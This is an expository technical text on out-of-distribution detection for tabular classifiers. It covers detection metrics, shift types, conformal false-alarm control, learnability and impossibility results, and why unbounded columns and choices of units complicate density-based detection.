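# Out-of-distribution detection with held-out classes as proxies for an unknown distribution

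## What out-of-distribution detection is and what is unknown in it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether each input to a trained model comes from the kind of data the model was trained on. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, illustrate this for tabular data with an online marketplace. Each row of the table describes one listing, and a classifier assigns the listing to a product category. Suppose the training rows covered shoes, lamps and books, and somebody now lists a bicycle. The classifier must pick one of its three labels. Most classifiers output probabilities that add up to one across the known labels, which leaves no probability for "none of these", and the chosen label can still have a high probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into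 a network trained to classify handwritten digits, it gave the digit it chose an average probability of 91%.

Here, a distribution is the process that produces the rows, which determines how often each combination of column values and label occurs. A row is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In most experiments, the OOD rows come from a class absent from training. An unknown class is one the deployed model never trained on, such as bicycles for the marketplace classifier.

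A detector works alongside the classifier. It computes a detection score for each row and flags the row as OOD when the score reaches a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods for images, defines the detector this way, with high scores for rows that look OOD. Many other papers compute a confidence instead and flag low values; changing the sign converts one into the other. At a given threshold, the false-alarm rate is the share of ID rows flagged, and the detection rate is the share of OOD rows flagged. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither is very informative alone.

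### The usual metrics, counted by hand

Suppose 24 test rows, 20 ID and 4 OOD, are sorted from the highest score to the lowest, giving this order: two OOD, one ID, one OOD, seven ID, one OOD, and twelve ID. A threshold just below the fourth row flags three of the four OOD rows and one of the 20 ID rows, for a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD row scores higher than a random ID row. There are 4 × 20 = 80 pairs of one OOD row and one ID row. The first two OOD rows score higher than all 20 ID rows, the third scores higher than 19, and the last scores higher than 12. The OOD row therefore scores higher in 71 of the 80 pairs,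 which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are OOD, and recall is the detection rate. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each OOD row in the list. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/12, which average 0.77. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the ratio of OOD to ID rows. With 200 ID rows, spread around the OOD rows in the same proportions, the AUROC stays at 0.89 but the AUPR drops to 0.57. The chance level also changes, because it is roughly the share of OOD rows in the test set, so Hendrycks and Gimpel print it next to every AUPR.

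FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. To compute it, one lowers the threshold until the detector flags at least 95% of the OOD rows, then measures the fraction of ID rows it has also flagged. The example has only four OOD rows, so the detector must flag all four. By then it has also flagged 8 of the 20 ID rows, so FPR95 is 40%.

All of this treats OOD rows as the "positive" side, the thing to find. Many papers call the ID rows positive instead. FPR95 then becomes the share of OOD rows that slip through when the detector accepts 95% of the ID rows. The same 24 rows in the same order give:

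| Metric | OOD rows positive | ID rows positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AUPR | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| FPR95 | 40% | 25% |

Only AUROC stays the same when the positive class is switched between in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state which one they use. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel for this choice, although Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUPR both ways and describe their ID examples as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, treats ID as positive. So does the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) when it explains FPR95, and it uses "false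 alarms" for OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID, the reverse of the usual meaning. An FPR95 copied from one paper into another paper's table may therefore be a different quantity from the other values there.

### Neighbouring tasks

Several older tasks resemble OOD detection, and their names often stand in for one another.

Outlier detection is the task of finding unusual rows in a data set that already contains them, while novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new observation belongs with a training set free of outliers. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, makes this distinction. Novelty detection also does not require class labels for the training rows.

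In open-set recognition, the model must classify rows of known classes correctly and reject rows of unknown ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard this as the same problem as OOD detection for a classifier, but tested differently. Open-set researchers split one data set by class, while OOD researchers train on one data set and use others as OOD. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's image benchmarks and found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. An experiment that removes a class from a table and then tries to detect it follows the open-set tradition, even if it is called OOD detection.

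Drift detection tests whether the distribution behind a stream of data has changed over time. It needs many observations because nobody can estimate a distribution from a single sample, as *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) points out. An OOD detector has to judge each row as it arrives, which makes it faster but less accurate. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detectors working on windows of images were effective once enough images had accumulated, whereas those working on single images gave immediate results with modest accuracy.

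### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

Suppose the marketplace receives two unfamiliar listings, the bicycle and a lamp from a new seller whose prices and descriptions are unlike those of the other sellers. The bicycle is an example of semantic shift, a change in which classes occur. The lamp is an example of covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the classes and the rule that links inputs to classes stay the same. Wu and colleagues want a detector that rejects the bicycle and accepts the lamp.

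Let X be the column values and Y the label. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Semantic shift changes P(Y) by adding classes that training did not include, and Yang and colleagues note that this naturally changes P(X) too. Wang and colleagues instead write semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. That formula fits familiar inputs whose labels have changed better than a new class, which normally brings new inputs.

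Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the application. Yang and colleagues give the example of medical image classification, where a cautious operator may want the model to refuse anything unlike its training data. For ordinary classification, Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID, because a dog classifier should still recognise the dog. Detectors do not automatically treat such images as ID. Zhang and colleagues added altered photographs of known classes to the ID side of a test on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On the harder group of OOD images, the AUROC of the simplest score (the highest class probability) then fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

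That harder group is called near-OOD and consists of data that closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data hardly resemble them. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near and images of digits, textures and scenery as far. *COOkeD* (2025) uses near-OOD for semantic shift alone and far-OOD for semantic shift combined with a large covariate shift. There is no agreed measure of nearness, though. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes distances between data sets with a pretrained image network and forms the groups with a clustering algorithm. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found the content too varied to judge by eye and grouped the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on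 them. The simplest score reaches 0.76 on the near group there and 0.85 on the far group, but some of that gap results from grouping the sets by detector performance.

### What exactly is missing

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states the problem as a statistical test on a single observation. Given one row x, we must decide between the hypothesis that x comes from the training distribution P and the hypothesis that it comes from some other distribution Q, which belongs to a family of alternatives. In a textbook test the statistician specifies that family, but in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection nobody can. We have no formula for P either, but we can estimate its properties from thousands of sample rows. For Q, we have no samples, no formula and no known range for its rows. The share of OOD rows among future inputs is also unknown, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026)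 models the deployed stream as a mixture of P and Q with an unknown weight.

The same asymmetry applies to the two rates. Anyone with fresh ID rows can pick a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the detection rate at that threshold depends on Q. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with two detectors for CIFAR-10, both set to a 5% false-alarm rate. ODIN missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, which contains small object photographs, and 51% of the images from SVHN, which contains house numbers. SNGP missed 14% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 5% of the SVHN images. Someone with only CIFAR-10 could not have determined any of these four miss rates or which detector to prefer.

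The definition of OOD creates a further difficulty. Zhang and colleagues propose a formal definition that counts Q as OOD if practically all of its probability falls where P has practically none, and they apply it to inputs and labels jointly. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals because the pair "this image, labelled car" never occurs under P. Every unknown class therefore qualifies, including one whose rows have the same column values as the rows of a known class. But the detector receives only the column values, not the label, so it can't distinguish those rows from rows of the known class even though they are OOD by definition.

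Researchers still need some OOD data to tune and compare detectors. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the set people choose for tuning may be hard to obtain and may not represent the real OOD inputs, which are often "unknown unknowns". Any data used in place of the unknown distribution are a proxy for it.

A held-out class provides a proxy from data already in hand. A researcher removes all of a class's labelled rows from training, trains on the remaining classes, and then scores the removed rows as if they were unknown. Because the researcher knows which rows belong to the held-out class, they can count how many the detector flags. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in 2016 with a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 subjects. They trained on 15, treated the other five as OOD and obtained an AUROC of 0.75. The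 procedure assumes that the class is absent from all the data used to train the model and the detector, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) documents a case in which it was not. The AUROC could also differ for a subject outside the original 20.

### A toy table

A small example table has two unbounded numeric columns and three equally common known classes. The classes are centred at (0,0), (6,0) and (0,6), and each row is its class centre plus independent normal noise of variance one in each column. About 99% of the rows of a class fall within 3 units of its centre, so the classes hardly overlap, and a good classifier makes almost no mistakes on ID rows.

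A row from an unknown class could be row A, at (3,3), in the gap between the clouds and equally far from all three centres. It could be row C, at (12,0), which is outside the clouds, past the second centre and as far from it as the first centre is. Or it could be row B, at (60,0), which is much further out in the same direction as C. Row B's second-column value is ordinary, but its first-column value is ten times the second centre's. The classifier gives each of these rows one of its three labels. The training rows are equally compatible with an unknown class that produces rows like A, rows like B or rows like C.

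## What can be guaranteed without knowing the unknown distribution

To see what we lose without a description of Q, the distribution of the OOD rows, it is easiest to start with the case where we have one.

### The best test needs both densities

If Q and the ID distribution P are both known, detection is a choice between two hypotheses, and Neyman and Pearson worked out the best test in 1933. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of P and Q, meaning the probability each places near row x per unit of space. The best detector flags x when the ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds a threshold, and no other detector with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. Flagging a small region adds false alarms in proportion to p and detections in proportion to q, so flagging the regions where q/p is highest gives the most detections for a given false-alarm rate.

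In the toy table, p is the average of three normal clouds. If the unknown class is a fourth cloud of the same shape, centred on row A at (3,3), the ratio at row A is e^9, about 8,100, and the best test flags row A. If the fourth cloud is instead centred on row C at (12,0), the ratio at row A drops to e^−36, practically zero, and the best test accepts row A. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test built for a cloud around C flags only rows whose first value is above about 7. It catches nearly every row of that cloud, but at most 3 in 100,000 rows of a cloud around A.

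The training data and p are the same in both cases. Without q, the ratio has no numerator, so the best test is undefined.

### Using the ID density alone

A common response is to estimate p and flag the rows where it is low. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) cites Bishop (1994) for this definition of the task. This method implicitly assumes that Q is uniform. If q is a constant c, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is c/p(x), which is high exactly where p(x) is low, so thresholding p is the best test against a uniform Q.

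Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and show that finding the low-density region can be treated as a two-class classification problem. One can generate artificial rows uniformly over the table's range, label them OOD and train a classifier to separate them from the real rows. The artificial rows serve as a proxy for the unknown class. Uniform sampling requires every column to be bounded, because there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range.

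What counts as uniform also depends on the units. Suppose the density of listing prices is 0.02 per dollar at $1 and 0.001 per dollar at $100, so the $100 listing looks more unusual. Switching to the natural logarithm of the price multiplies each density by the price, giving 0.02 and 0.10, so the $1 listing now looks more unusual. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) uses this change-of-variables rule to argue that density-based detection needs explicit prior knowledge even when the density model has no error. The ratio q/p stays the same because a change of units multiplies q and p by the same factor at any given price.

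A perfect model of P can even be worse at detecting OOD data than a wrong one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath construct a model whose density is proportional to p/q. This density does not match the ID data, but thresholding it is the same as thresholding the ratio, so it detects OOD data better than the true p whenever P and Q overlap and q is not constant.

### Controlling false alarms with a calibration set

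The false-alarm rate is easier. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any detection score. One sets aside n clean ID rows as a calibration set, trains the detector on the other rows, and computes the score of every calibration row. With high scores meaning OOD, the conformal p-value of a new row is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

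The detector flags the row if this value is at most the chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose n = 199 and the new row is ID. Its score and the 199 calibration scores are then 200 draws from one distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The p-value is at most 0.05 when no more than nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. This puts the new row in the top ten, which has probability 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. This level requires at least 19 calibration rows, because with 18 the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, which is above 0.05, and the detector never flags anything.

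This argument holds whatever Q is and however poor the score is. A score from a random number generator gets the same 5% guarantee, and its detection rate is also 5%. The argument does require ID rows in deployment to be exchangeable with the calibration rows, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution. If the marketplace gains many new sellers whose lamps look different, the false-alarm rate can rise well above 5% even though no new class has appeared.

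The 5% is also an average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one. For a continuous score, the false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a known distribution, which is Beta(10, 190) for n = 199 and a 5% level. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 2.8% and 7.8%. Larger calibration sets narrow this range, but slowly when the level is small. Bates and colleagues note that a 1% level can still produce a rate above 1.5% with 1,600 calibration rows. They also adjust the p-values so that the bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment makes the detector less sensitive because it raises p-values, for example from 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration rows.

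*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how one calibration set fixes the conversion from score to p-value for every row in a batch, so the p-values are not independent. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into a single test of whether a batch contains any outliers. With three test rows per calibration row and a nominal level of 5%, the test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time in large samples.

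Despite the dependence between the p-values, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ID rows among the flagged rows. At a 10% level with 1,000 rows, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.0001, and flags the k rows with the smallest p-values. This limits wasted inspections without knowledge of Q, but flagging nothing also satisfies this guarantee. With 199 calibration rows, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure flags either at least 50 rows or none.

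### Why no detector works against every Q

There is no similar bound for the detection rate. For any detector, let Q be P restricted to the acceptance region, which is the set of rows the detector doesn't flag. Sampling from Q amounts to drawing ID rows and discarding those the detector would flag, so the detection rate on Q is zero. If the false-alarm rate is above zero, Q still differs from P, because P sometimes produces rows outside the region.

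Suppose the detector for the toy table flags the 5% of ID rows with the lowest density. It then accepts rows inside a disc of radius 2.45 around each centre, and Q consists of the three clouds with their outer edges removed. An operator might not mind missing such a mild change, but the detector also completely misses every other distribution inside the discs, including an unknown class whose rows all lie within 0.1 units of (0,0). Improving the detector changes which distributions it misses, but there will always be some unless it flags every row.

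Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a related result with a different construction, which changes the distribution of the rows but not the distribution of their scores. For almost any score, including one that uses the true p, there is a Q different from P for which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In the toy table, for example, the density at a row effectively depends only on its distance from the nearest centre. Rotating each ID row around its centre until it lies directly to the right produces new rows that form three horizontal lines, with a second value of exactly 0 or 6. The lines would be obvious in a plot, but rotation preserves each row's distance from its centre, so the densities have the same distribution as before and a density threshold does no better than guessing. P gives these lines zero probability, so their distribution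 Q meets even the strict definition of OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A detector that looked for second values of exactly 0 or 6 would catch these rows, but it would miss other OOD rows.

### When detection can be learned

In both constructions, someone picks Q after seeing the detector. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead fix a family of possible distributions in advance and study whether some training algorithm does well on all of them. The algorithm receives only labelled ID rows and chooses a rule from a given set. Each rule assigns a row to a known class or flags it as OOD. Deployment mixes ID and OOD rows in an unknown proportion. Detection is learnable if, as the number of training rows grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule in the set, at a rate that holds for every pair of P and Q in the family.

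Overlap between P and Q is enough to prevent this:

1. The algorithm never sees OOD rows, so its choice of rule can't depend on Q or on the proportion of OOD rows.
2. That proportion could be anything, so the chosen rule must be close to the best possible both on ID rows alone and on OOD rows alone.
3. Suppose the set contains rules with practically no errors on ID rows, and also rules with practically no errors on OOD rows. A rule that flags everything is an example of the latter.
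4. Some rows occur under both P and Q. Flagging them causes errors on ID rows, and accepting them causes errors on OOD rows.
5. No single rule can therefore be close to the best on both, and no algorithm can find one.

Fang and colleagues derive from this that detection is not learnable over the family of all possible pairs unless every rule in the set flags exactly the same rows. Measuring AUROC instead of the error removes the unknown proportion from the problem, but different choices of Q still require different rankings. Detection is therefore still not learnable if any two available scores order some pair of rows differently.

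The obvious next step is to rule out overlap. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its rows can occur, and the assumption of disjoint supports is that no row can occur under both P and Q. A perfect model of P would then detect every OOD row, because p is zero there. But the algorithm has only a finite sample of P, and Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

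- for every possible row, the set contains some rule that flags it;
- there is no limit on how many different rows a rule can accept;
- the set of rules has a finite VC dimension.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, but here it leaves the rules too inflexible to fit every shape the boundary between P and Q could take. Neural networks with common activation functions have a finite VC dimension, so the result applies to them.

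Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, and each restricts something:

- *Finitely many possible rows.* With disjoint supports and one known class, detection is learnable if the set contains almost every conceivable rule. Under their conditions, this is also necessary if the set includes the rule that never flags. For fully connected neural networks and disjoint supports, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible rows is finite.
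- *Finitely many possible ID distributions.* If the rows also lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each P there must be a single rule that is close to the best on P and also close to the best on every Q that the family pairs with P.
- *Limited densities.* Some results assume that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between fixed positive limits relative to a known reference distribution. This prevents Q from concentrating on a tiny region.

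The compatibility condition makes the role of Q most explicit, because checking it requires first listing the OOD distributions that can occur. A table with an unbounded real-valued column also fails two of the requirements above, since it has infinitely many possible rows and they don't lie in a bounded region.

### How many rows are enough

Fang and colleagues require one error rate that holds for the whole family, which fixes the necessary number of training rows before anyone has seen the data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability. They also define a weaker version, non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm may keep requesting ID rows until it is ready to stop. It must stop eventually, but the number of rows can depend on P. Several negative results then become positive:

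| Assumption about P and Q | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports further apart than a known distance τ | Yes | Only with a known limit on the width of P's support |
| Disjoint supports, and the density of P or of Q changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Only with a known limit on the width of P's support |
| Disjoint supports, and P's support is convex | No, with two or more columns | No, with two or more columns |
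| As above, and P has a density | Yes | No, with two or more columns |

Disjoint supports alone are still not enough for a useful guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri use a set of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite ID sample doesn't reveal which number is missing, and the unknown class could lie exactly there. This set has a VC dimension of 1, so the example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect rule exists. If α is the share of OOD rows in deployment, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of ID and OOD distributions with disjoint supports. With α = 10%, that bound is 9%, while accepting every row gives an error of 10%.

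The positive results come from a cautious procedure. It lists every pair of P and Q in the family that could have produced the training rows, and accepts a new row only if the row lies outside the support of Q in every one of those pairs. It never accepts an OOD row, so the only remaining question is how many ID rows it flags.

If the gap τ is known, no OOD row can lie within τ of a training row, so a simplified version of the procedure accepts any row within τ of a training row and flags the rest. With more training rows, the accepted region covers more of P and false alarms decline. If P can be arbitrarily wide, no number of rows fixed in advance is certain to cover it, so the uniform result needs a limit on the width.

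If the support is convex, any row between two possible ID rows is also a possible ID row. The detector can then accept the convex hull of the training rows, the smallest convex region containing them. With one column, the hull is the range from the minimum to the maximum, and detection is uniformly learnable. With two columns, Garov and Chaudhuri describe a P that puts nearly all of its probability on the circumference of a circle. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses nearly all of P.

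In the toy table, whether a detector flags row A depends on what it assumes. Normal noise can land anywhere, so the support of P is the whole plane and no unknown class satisfies even the assumption of disjoint supports. If the clouds instead stop 3 units from their centres, row A, at (3,3), is 1.24 units outside the nearest ones. A detector that assumes a gap of 1 unit will flag it, but one that assumes convex support will accept it once the training rows surround it, because it lies midway between two of the centres. Both detectors flag rows B and C.

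The training data can't show which assumption is right. The gap τ depends on the unknown class as much as on P, so an operator who sets it too high loses the guarantee and can't detect this from the ID data. The same is true of an operator who wrongly assumes disjoint supports.

### Learning from an unlabelled deployment sample

Another way to get a guarantee is to collect data that contain some of the unknowns. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. A new sample contains some species the classifier was never trained on. Nobody has labelled them, but biologists may have a good idea of how common they are. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and up to a chosen error.

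The method uses a clean set of ID rows and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the rows are unknown. Let F₀, Fₐ and Fₘ be the shares of ID, unknown and mixture rows that score at or below some threshold. Then

Fₘ = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ, and so Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀)/α.

Every term on the right can be estimated or is assumed known, so we can estimate the detection rate, 1 − Fₐ, without labeling any unknown rows. For example, suppose the mixture has 1,000 rows and α is 10%, so about 900 rows are ID and 100 are unknown. At some threshold the detector flags 4% of the clean rows and 120 of the mixture rows. About 36 of the 120 should be ID, which leaves 84 unknown rows and a detection rate of about 84%. At a lower threshold it flags 10% of the clean rows and 185 of the mixture rows. About 90 of those should be ID, which leaves about 95 unknown rows and a detection rate of about 95%.

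The estimate becomes unreliable when α is small, because it is calculated by dividing a small difference between two noisy numbers by α. Liu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient sample size in each of the two sets. If the target is to detect 95% of unknown rows, and we want to be 95% sure of detecting at least 90%, the formula gives about 7,900 rows per set when α is 50%, about 315,000 when α is 10%, and about 35 million when α is 1%. Their experiments show that the formula is pessimistic, but small samples can still miss the target. On simulated data with α at 1% and a target of 98%, the average detection rate was 71% with 100 rows per set and 93% with 10,000.

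They also tested the method on six public data sets from the UCI repository, dividing the classes of each into known and unknown. The detection rate was very close to the 95% target on the three data sets with the most rows. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending on the data set and on α. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but there are more false alarms because the threshold has to drop until enough unknown rows are above it.

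An upper bound on α can replace the exact value, as long as unknown rows don't tend to score lower than ID rows. Using the bound lowers the threshold and adds false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, detection rates rose by 1 to 5 points and false-alarm rates by 1 to 34 points. The bound has to come from outside knowledge, because unknown rows that look exactly like ID rows increase α without changing the mixture.

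The method also assumes that later unknown rows come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share may change. The guarantee therefore covers unknowns that are already arriving, but provides little assurance about a class that first appears next year. Liu and colleagues say this assumption makes the method unsuitable against an adversary, who can switch to something new. The ID part of the mixture also has to match the clean set. If the marketplace's lamps have changed since the clean rows were collected, the calculation attributes the difference to unknown products.

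### Whether real unknowns are worst cases

One reply to the impossibility results is that nobody expects to meet these strange distributions, because real unknown classes are things like bicycles rather than ID data with its edges removed. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because the methods may face average cases rather than worst cases. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath similarly argue that the distributions behind CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers probably have disjoint supports, since one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution however many samples one took. They therefore blame estimation error when a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher density than its own training images.

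This reply is reasonable, and the impossibility theorems don't contradict it. They rule out a detector that works for every Q, but they don't determine how well a detector does on the Qs that actually occur. However, a guarantee about the average case requires information about the unknowns, because the average depends on how likely each Q is. If Q is random, any detector's average detection rate equals its detection rate on the average of the possible Qs, weighted by their probabilities. If that average has density q̄, then by Neyman and Pearson's argument the best detector on average thresholds q̄(x)/p(x), and the numerator is again missing.

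In the toy table, suppose the unknown class is equally likely to be a cloud around A or a cloud around C. The best test against the average of these two distributions detects more than 95% of the rows from either cloud at a 5% false-alarm rate, far more than a test built for the wrong cloud. If the unknown class is instead a tight cluster at (0,0), this test detects none of it.

So the disagreement is about where q̄ could come from. ID rows alone can't supply it, however many there are. The known classes might, if the unknown class is exchangeable with them, because each class held out of training would then be an example of what an unknown class can look like.

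## Why unbounded table columns make detection harder

A pixel has a fixed range, usually 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to 0 to 1. Every image of a given size is therefore a point in the same finite cube, whether it shows a dog, a house number or random noise. Many table columns are unbounded, meaning they lack a fixed maximum or minimum. A listing can cost $5 or $5 million, and a network connection can carry any number of bytes. In these columns, an unknown class can have values thousands of times larger than any in the training data. A detector's behaviour on such values depends on its built-in assumptions rather than on data.

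### Artificial outliers need a box

Anyone who uses uniform artificial rows in place of an unknown class must choose a finite box to draw them from, because no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded column. It would have to give the same probability to each of infinitely many non-overlapping intervals of length one, so the probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one.

The choice of box largely determines the result. Suppose the ID values are standard normal and a detector accepts everything in [−2, 2]. Of the uniform outliers on [−10, 10], a fifth land in the accepted range, so the detector catches 80%. On [−1000, 1000] it catches 99.8%. A much laxer detector that accepts [−5, 5] looks clearly worse with the small box and almost as good with the large one:

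| Accepted range | False-alarm rate | Caught, box [−10, 10] | Caught, box [−1000, 1000] |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 4.6% | 80% | 99.8% |
| [−5, 5] | under 0.0001% | 50% | 99.5% |

The choice of box also affects a classifier trained on the artificial rows. With equal numbers of real and artificial rows, the ideal classifier flags a value as OOD when the uniform density exceeds the ID density. The thresholds are ±2.04 for the small box and ±3.66 for the large one, so a value of 3 is OOD with the small box and ID with the large one. Most rows from the large box are also of little use for training, because only about eight in 1,000 artificial values have a magnitude between 2 and 10, the range where the classifier's boundary should be.

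For images, the cube of possible pixel values is a natural box. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) trains image classifiers to give every class equal probability on noise images. Half of these have uniformly random pixels, and the other half are training images with their pixels shuffled. Tables have no good equivalent of the shuffled images, because swapping a price with a weight makes no sense. Shuffling each column's values between rows is possible, but it never produces a value outside the training range. In the toy table, it would create some rows around (6,6) but none around row B, at (60,0).

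### Density rankings depend on units

Estimating the density directly avoids the box, but the ranking of points by density then depends on the units, as it did for the $1 and $100 listings. Suppose the natural logarithm of a column is standard normal. The density at x = 0.368 is then higher than at x = 1 in raw units (0.658 against 0.399) but lower in log units (0.242 against 0.399).

The choice between raw and log units changes which rows a detector flags. A detector that accepts the densest 95% of the distribution accepts values from 0.026 to 5.19 if density is measured in raw units, and values from 0.14 to 7.10 if it is measured in log units. Both versions have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but only the raw-unit version flags a value of 6, and only the log-unit version flags a value of 0.05.

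Converting dollars to euros or standardising a column doesn't change how points rank by density, because it multiplies every density by the same constant. The ranking changes when a conversion stretches some parts of the column more than others, as taking logs or switching from miles per gallon to gallons per mile does. The choice of units also determines which distribution counts as uniform. For prices between $1 and $1,000, a distribution uniform in dollars puts 0.9% of listings below $10, while one uniform in log dollars puts a third there.

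In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh show that if the ID density is positive everywhere on a convex space, an invertible change to a single column can make the density at each row equal any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum. Such a change can therefore produce almost any ranking of the rows without losing information about them. Converting the data to a standard shape, such as a normal distribution, doesn't remove the ambiguity. With at least two columns, one can still exchange the densities of any two rows without changing the overall distribution.

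Le Lan and Dinh accept that nobody picks units to defeat a detector, but they argue that input features often come from systems that nobody fully understands. Units are an even greater concern for tables, because taking logs of a price is routine and is enough to reverse the ranking in the lognormal example.

### How models extrapolate

A classifier doesn't need an explicit box or density, but it still has to assign a probability to a row with a value of 60 when the training data stop near 9. That probability depends mostly on the type of model.

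**ReLU networks.** A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The argument by Hein and colleagues about rows far from the data goes as follows:

1. For any given row, each unit is either on or off. As long as this pattern doesn't change, every class score is a linear function of the columns plus a constant.
2. There are finitely many patterns, and they divide the space into finitely many convex regions.
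3. A straight line can't leave a convex region and return to it. If we keep multiplying a row by larger numbers, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
4. In that region, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical weights there, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.
5. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities and depends only on the gaps. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. In the limit, one class gets a probability of 1.

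This holds for almost every direction. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. The theorem requires an unbounded space, so it applies to a table with unbounded columns but not directly to images.

Even a well-trained model can show this effect. In the toy table, the exact log-odds of the second class against the first are 6x₁ − 18, where x₁ is the first column. They are 18 at the second centre, 54 at row C and 342 at row B. If a row must belong to one of the three known classes, row B almost certainly belongs to the second, so the high confidence is correct.

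**One extreme column.** Multiplying every column at once is an unusual kind of shift for a table. It is more common for one column to go wrong, for instance when somebody enters grams instead of kilograms. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, let a single column grow while the others stay fixed. Their theorem also covers ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and considers four uncertainty scores:

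- the highest class probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely;
- the mutual information, which is the part of that entropy due to disagreement between the networks.

As the column grows, each score converges to a fixed value. The theorem assumes that in the outermost region of each network, every class score depends on every column. If the class scores also all change at different rates as the column grows, the probability of one class in a single network tends to 1.

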